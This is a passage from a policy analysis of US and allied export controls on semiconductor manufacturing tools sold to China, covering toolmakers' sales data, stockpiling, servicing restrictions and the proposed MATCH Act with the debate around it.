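Most of the data also predate the most important listings. Four of the five toolmakers had already finished their 2024 fiscal year when BIS restricted SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Partial figures through March and April 2025 show ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies below their 2024 level but still above their 2022 level. The committee had thought the two toolmakers were unlikely to stop selling to the newly listed firms. It said the fall could reflect a temporary adjustment, purchases delayed until later in the year, or a lasting change, but a few months of sales data are not enough to tell which.

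The inquiry produced almost nothing on South Korea. The five toolmakers make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking tools by value, and none of them is Korean. The committee did not ask Samsung or SK Hynix about HBM. Its report discusses HBM as a bottleneck in China's production of AI chips and mentions South Korea as a place where companies build tools, but it contains no sales figures for either. The report names the Netherlands and Japan in its call for allied alignment. It is therefore evidence about gaps in Japanese and Dutch controls, and analysts who want to make the same case about South Korea have to rely on legal comparisons like Allen and Goldston's.

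### Stockpiling and the decline in sales

Some of the toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending, so in 2023 and 2024 the companies filled a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. The committee's totals are consistent with this, as they imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from between $63 billion and $69 billion in 2022 to about $60 billion in 2024. According to AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Tokyo Electron had similarly told investors that Chinese customers invested heavily in older types of chip throughout the year while spending on the most advanced ones was being adjusted.

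Gregory Allen had studied the same market in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024. He collected the Chinese revenue of six companies, the five toolmakers and Japan's Advantest, and found that it grew both before and after the controls began. For the three American firms, it grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). This does not fit well with a simple account of backfill, in which American sales should have suffered as Japanese sales rose.

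Allen thought the most likely cause was stockpiling before each expected tightening of the rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had. If Allen is right, the committee's $38 billion figure reflects an unusual peak, and some of those purchases were a response to the controls themselves.

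He also found that American companies had taken advantage of the limits of US law. In 2016, the three firms' tool sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of tools exported there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies increasingly shipped from factories abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way around the controls. The figures support the argument he later made with Goldston that controls are easy to evade without a rule like the FDPR.

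Sales since then mostly support Allen's forecast. TrendForce's *TEL Raises Full-year Forecast* (2024) reported that China supplied nearly 50 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the quarter before August 2024. By October 2025, the industry's Chinese sales had begun to decline, partly because of new regulations, according to Mark Dougherty, president of the company's US unit. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) reported his remark and said he welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. The Japanese government does not appear to have answered the committee in public.

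The decline continued into 2026. Combined sales to China by Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, three Japanese makers of tools that form circuits on wafers, fell by nearly 20 percent in a year, according to Nikkei figures that TrendForce (2026) reported in June. China's share of ASML's sales fell to 19 percent in the first quarter, 8 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Neither figure separates restricted buyers from others, so neither shows whether the gap the committee measured has narrowed.

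Losing Chinese business has not hurt Tokyo Electron much. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, predicted that tools for advanced chips would make up for the decline, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). Reuters' *Asia chip firms see strong AI demand; market jitters continue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company forecast an 87 percent rise in operating profit, to 1.17 trillion yen. The committee had argued that toolmakers could do without China in the long run. It relied on remarks that the heads of ASML and KLA made in 2022, before their companies' dependence on China peaked. Tokyo Electron's forecast is better evidence of that, at least while the boom in AI chips lasts.

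### Country-wide bans and the fallback

The central one of the committee's nine recommendations was that BIS stop relying on lists of buyers and instead require a licence, with a presumption of denial, to sell anyone in China a tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers. Factories widely use wafers of this size for chips at about 90 nanometres and below, and use only this size for the more advanced types. Existing country-wide controls cover around three dozen types of tool, defined by technical features that a manufacturer can try to design around. The committee thought wafer size would be virtually impossible to design around. Under its proposal, BIS would grant licences only where a Chinese company already makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool.

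The committee also wanted country-wide controls on the node-agnostic tools that BIS restricts only for certain factories. Its best evidence is ASML's sales. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of three of the company's newer immersion lithography machines to all of China. Chinese orders for the two most advanced then dropped to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. That model was restricted only for certain advanced factories, though it can help to make 7-nanometre chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) still described purchases of older immersion machines as a critical gap last June. The committee gave no comparable model-by-model account of Tokyo Electron's sales.

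The committee acknowledged that a ban this wide would reach far beyond AI and affect a significant amount of ordinary chip production in China. It also predicted that without the five companies' tools, the country's output of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". Its data do not support so strong a claim, because they do not show how long Chinese factories could run on machines they already have. Allen's account suggests that many of those machines were still waiting to be installed.

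Other recommendations would tighten the controls on particular firms and close off routes around them:

- BIS should list makers of logic chips at 45 nanometres and below, where it had used 16 nanometres as the threshold, and should add CXMT.
- Allied toolmakers should stop selling any tools to restricted companies.
- The United States should control important components of chipmaking tools and update the list every year with the industry's advice.
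- Factories anywhere that use American or allied tools should not be allowed to use Chinese ones.

A week before the committee published its report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to curb evasion with its "affiliates rule" of 30 September 2025. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by a listed one. The committee wanted a lower threshold for Chinese chip factories, and pointed out that companies in China can help each other evade controls without any ownership link. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule would have changed little for Tokyo Electron's shipments from Japan, because most of them are exempt from American licensing.

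Opinions differ, even within CSIS, on whether broader bans would slow or help Chinese toolmakers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* blames broad unilateral controls, which lead Chinese factories to replace American tools in particular. Allen accepted that the controls made China keener to build its own tools, but he traced its policy of self-reliance back to at least 2006 and noted that growth in Chinese toolmakers' research spending slowed after 2021. The committee went further and argued that a complete ban would force China to replace every type of tool at once, with fewer factories where it could test the replacements.

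Chinese toolmakers have grown. Allen put their share of purchases in China at 9.6 percent in 2023, and cited an estimate of 15 percent by the research firm Bernstein. Huatai Securities estimated 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025). Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but that their gross margins mostly did not improve. These figures are consistent with either view, because foreign tools were harder to buy and, after years of stockpiling, less urgently needed.

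The committee preferred that allies agree to impose bans themselves. It suggested offering lower tariffs and joint investment in return, and wanted any trade deal with Japan or the European Union to limit what Tokyo Electron and ASML could sell to China. If the allies still refused, the committee said BIS should apply the FDPR to their tools, using the December 2024 test. This would need only a small legal change, in which BIS widened the range of tools covered and withdrew the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands.

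## Servicing of installed tools and the bill to impose US rules on allies

A ban on selling new machines does not affect the ones already in Chinese factories. Those machines need servicing, which involves much more than repairs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, defines servicing to include installation, calibration, testing, software updates, training and adjustments to the production process, whether done remotely or by engineers on site. Spare parts come under separate provisions because they are goods.

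A wafer goes through hundreds of production steps, and the machines must stay extremely precise while their parts wear and their settings drift. When a machine drifts too far, the factory must stop it or accept more faulty chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that factories cannot keep their production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, predicts that an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This prediction assumes that Chinese engineers could not learn the work and that factories could not find parts elsewhere. The committee makes a more cautious claim about competitiveness, but an uncompetitive factory may still make chips for a customer like Huawei, which has few other suppliers.

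Installation may be the most important of these services in the short run. If Gregory Allen of CSIS is right that Chinese factories stockpiled tools faster than they could use them, a ban on installation would still affect the machines in storage, which a sales ban comes too late to block.

### Who may work in a Chinese chip factory

The gap in allied law is easiest to see in a hypothetical factory that makes advanced chips in China with machines from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron:

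1. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support production there, whoever built the machines. In October 2023, BIS exempted Americans employed by companies with headquarters in Japan and certain other allied countries.
2. Japan restricts such services only when they contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it does not count advanced chip production as a contribution.
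3. A Japanese engineer can therefore stay and keep Tokyo Electron's machines running, unless the work involves handing over goods or technology that Japan controls separately.

South Korea's services controls have the same limit, although its industrial-technology law can stop some transfers of know-how. Allen and Goldston note that Taiwan uses rules outside its export-control system to restrict its citizens and firms from supporting China's chip industry. An ally can therefore restrict this kind of work without calling it a weapons matter.

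How much maintenance the gap allows is hard to estimate. The House committee's figure of $38 billion for Chinese spending in 2024 combines machines and services, so it does not show what Chinese factories paid Tokyo Electron for maintenance.

### Reinterpreting allied law or using General Prohibition 10

Allen and Goldston want allies to reinterpret their existing powers over weapons of mass destruction, as Washington did in 2022. This would leave each government in charge of its own citizens and might not need new legislation. However, Tokyo and Seoul would have to accept the legal argument behind the American rule, which Allen and Goldston call "novel". A government unwilling to restrict servicing could reject the argument.

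The House Select Committee on the CCP would use General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that forbids anyone to service an item subject to US export regulations if they know it was exported in violation of them. The rule could apply to machines that reached a Chinese factory through a shell company. It would not apply to most of the tools the committee counted, if the toolmakers sold them legally. BIS approved many sales to SMIC, and a machine that Tokyo Electron shipped from Japan under the December 2024 exemption may not be subject to the US regulations. To stop anyone from servicing those machines, Washington would first have to extend its jurisdiction over them.

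### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would do that if allies did not act themselves. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors, among them John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee. The Republican Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, with one other Republican and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. Both bills follow the same sequence:

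1. American diplomats immediately start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls.
2. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and factories that the law covers.
3. By day 150, the United States extends its country-wide controls to all listed tools made in America, and the two departments tell Congress which allies have matched them.
4. If an ally has not, the United States applies the same controls to tools from that country, bans its exports of any item within reach of American law to the covered factories, and requires a licence for servicing there, which officials must refuse.

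The listed tools must include all immersion lithography machines, equipment for cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition, and the tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM. The House bill adds that the listing applies regardless of a machine's performance, so ASML could no longer sell Chinese factories its older immersion models. For other tools, the main test is whether China already makes a comparable product in quantity. The Senate bill sets the quantity at 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries it treats as adversaries. Components count as well as complete machines.

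The covered factories include all those run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). They also include the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, which closes the third gap that Kevin Wolf described to the Senate in 2023. The House definition extends to any factory that has ever made chips at Huawei's direction. Read literally, that definition could cover factories outside China, which was probably not intended.

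The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee worked from a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and adopted one further amendment by Baumgartner.

| | House bill as introduced | House substitute | Senate bill as introduced |
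|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Policy on licences for tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required | Licence required, policy of denial |
| Chinese companies named in the opening statement | 15 | None | 5 |
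| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

The substitute is ambiguous about servicing. It requires officials to certify every year that they review applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to goods, but it does not directly require them to refuse licences.

The Senate bill gives the administration more freedom than the House texts do to refrain from imposing US rules on an ally's exports. Officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. Under the House texts, the rules take effect unless officials certify that every ally has complied.

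The Senate's extension could also allow more backfill, because it postpones only the allies' deadline. American companies could be under the wider bans for up to 90 days while foreign competitors were still free to sell. The House substitute bars officials from using the extension in a way that leaves allied controls weaker than American ones.

### Japan and South Korea under the bill

These texts name neither Japan nor South Korea. Any country that makes a covered tool and is not an adversary counts as an "allied supplier country". The term clearly covers Japan and probably covers South Korea, whose deposition tools CSIS considered a serious backfill risk.

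Japan could probably list more tools in time, since it put its January 2025 proposal into force after 131 days. Matching the other American controls would be harder, because Japan doesn't require a licence for servicing chip factories and uses its End User List only to tell exporters to check more closely. The bill allows different controls with "the same practical effect", so METI would not have to copy the American presumption of denial if it refused nearly all applications.

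If Japan missed the deadline, Japanese toolmakers could lose the exemption they have had since December 2024. The House substitute mentions two possible methods: removing such exemptions and restricting the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction. For instance, BIS could let a foreign toolmaker buy an American laser only for machines that would not go to China. BIS would also have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

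South Korea would lose less, because its toolmakers never had the full exemption. The main changes would be wider controls on node-agnostic tools, the ban on supplying covered factories and the restriction on servicing. None of the bills specifically lists HBM, which already needs an American licence. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories in China would generally be exempt from the country-wide controls on tool exports as long as they remained foreign-owned, but new factories would not be exempt.

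Under both House texts, if one ally fails to match the controls, the American licence requirement applies to all servicing at covered factories, including work by companies from countries that have complied. Japanese engineers' work could therefore require a licence if South Korea failed to match the controls, even if Japan had done so. The Senate bill limits the requirement to equipment under the jurisdiction of the ally that failed.

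### Objections to applying American law abroad

The Dutch government rejects the bill's extraterritorial reach and insists that countries should decide their own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government in November 2026, and some called for European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Digitimes.

The sponsors reply that the deadline is leverage for negotiations and that uniform controls serve the allies' collective security, as in the Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. The sponsors' summary makes the bill sound more lenient than it is. It refers to allies that cannot "demonstrate progress" within 150 days, but the bill requires controls to be in place by then, and progress only qualifies an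 ally for an extension. The United States can lift its rules once an ally adopts equivalent ones. Tokyo could then issue its own licences again, but it would still have to follow a policy set in Washington, so the reply only partly answers the Dutch objection.

Japanese and South Korean statements that predate the bill differ. The head of Tokyo Electron's US unit had welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo, but that does not mean the company would accept a deadline backed by American rules. South Korea's trade minister had called for more than unilateral action.

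China could retaliate against governments or companies. Beijing denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Allen and Goldston, China also has an "unreliable entities" list and newer export rules that it could use against foreign firms, so a toolmaker that obeyed Washington might face penalties in China. CSIS suggests that Seoul might prefer to let American law take the blame, which could give governments some protection from retaliation. If other allies thought the same way, some might deliberately let the deadline pass, but their companies would be no safer.

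Toolmakers would also lose revenue that helps pay for research. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and 快科技 puts China's share of the company's 2026 sales at about 20 percent. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories should save some of that business. Tokyo Electron forecasts much higher profits in 2026 despite weaker Chinese demand, which suggests that it could absorb a loss now, but a ban would still be in force if the AI boom ended. American toolmakers have mixed interests because the bill would restrict their Japanese competitors but also widen the bans on their own sales. All three bills faced significant opposition from the technology industry in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website.

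ASML argues that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese tools. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, replied that China cannot make its own chips without the machines and parts the bill covers and probably will not be able to for years. His claim is too sweeping for chips in general, but China's record in lithography supports part of it. A 2015 Chinese roadmap aimed for domestic immersion machines by 2025, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China had not produced a commercially viable one by October 2025.

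The committee also argued that a ban could hardly make Beijing try harder. China's main state chip fund had already raised an estimated $100 billion over three rounds, and the committee thought Chinese toolmakers might be unable to use more money. But toolmakers also need customers, and a ban would push Chinese factories to buy local machines they would otherwise have avoided. Toolmakers would then learn from seeing those machines in regular use. So Mast may be right about the next few years and ASML about the longer term.

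Foreign toolmakers might also try to escape the bill's controls by redesigning their machines without American parts. This would be difficult, because the bill covers foreign products that contain any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. According to CSIS, that presumption applies to almost every chip in the world. A toolmaker would therefore also need chips from a factory that used no American equipment, software or technology. Replacing American parts could still help protect toolmakers against later restrictions, such as limits on the supply of those parts.

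### Status in the annual defence bill

The sponsors have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. In June 2026 Baumgartner offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It kept the 240 days but required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to cover, and let them send some findings to Congress in confidence.

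*Tech* reported on 15 July that the Senate was due to include the MATCH Act in the manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of changes that the bill's leaders put forward together. The administration had not yet taken a public position. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. On 25 November, 快科技 reported that Congress was still negotiating the MATCH Act's text.

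The Senate had still not passed the export controls in early December. In remarks that his office released on 6 December, Banks urged it to do so without delay and said that Ricketts and two other senators had export-control legislation "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He was probably referring to the MATCH Act, since Ricketts is its Senate sponsor. As evidence of public support, Banks cited a new survey in which 57 percent of Americans favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. That question did not cover chipmaking tools or the use of American law against allied companies.
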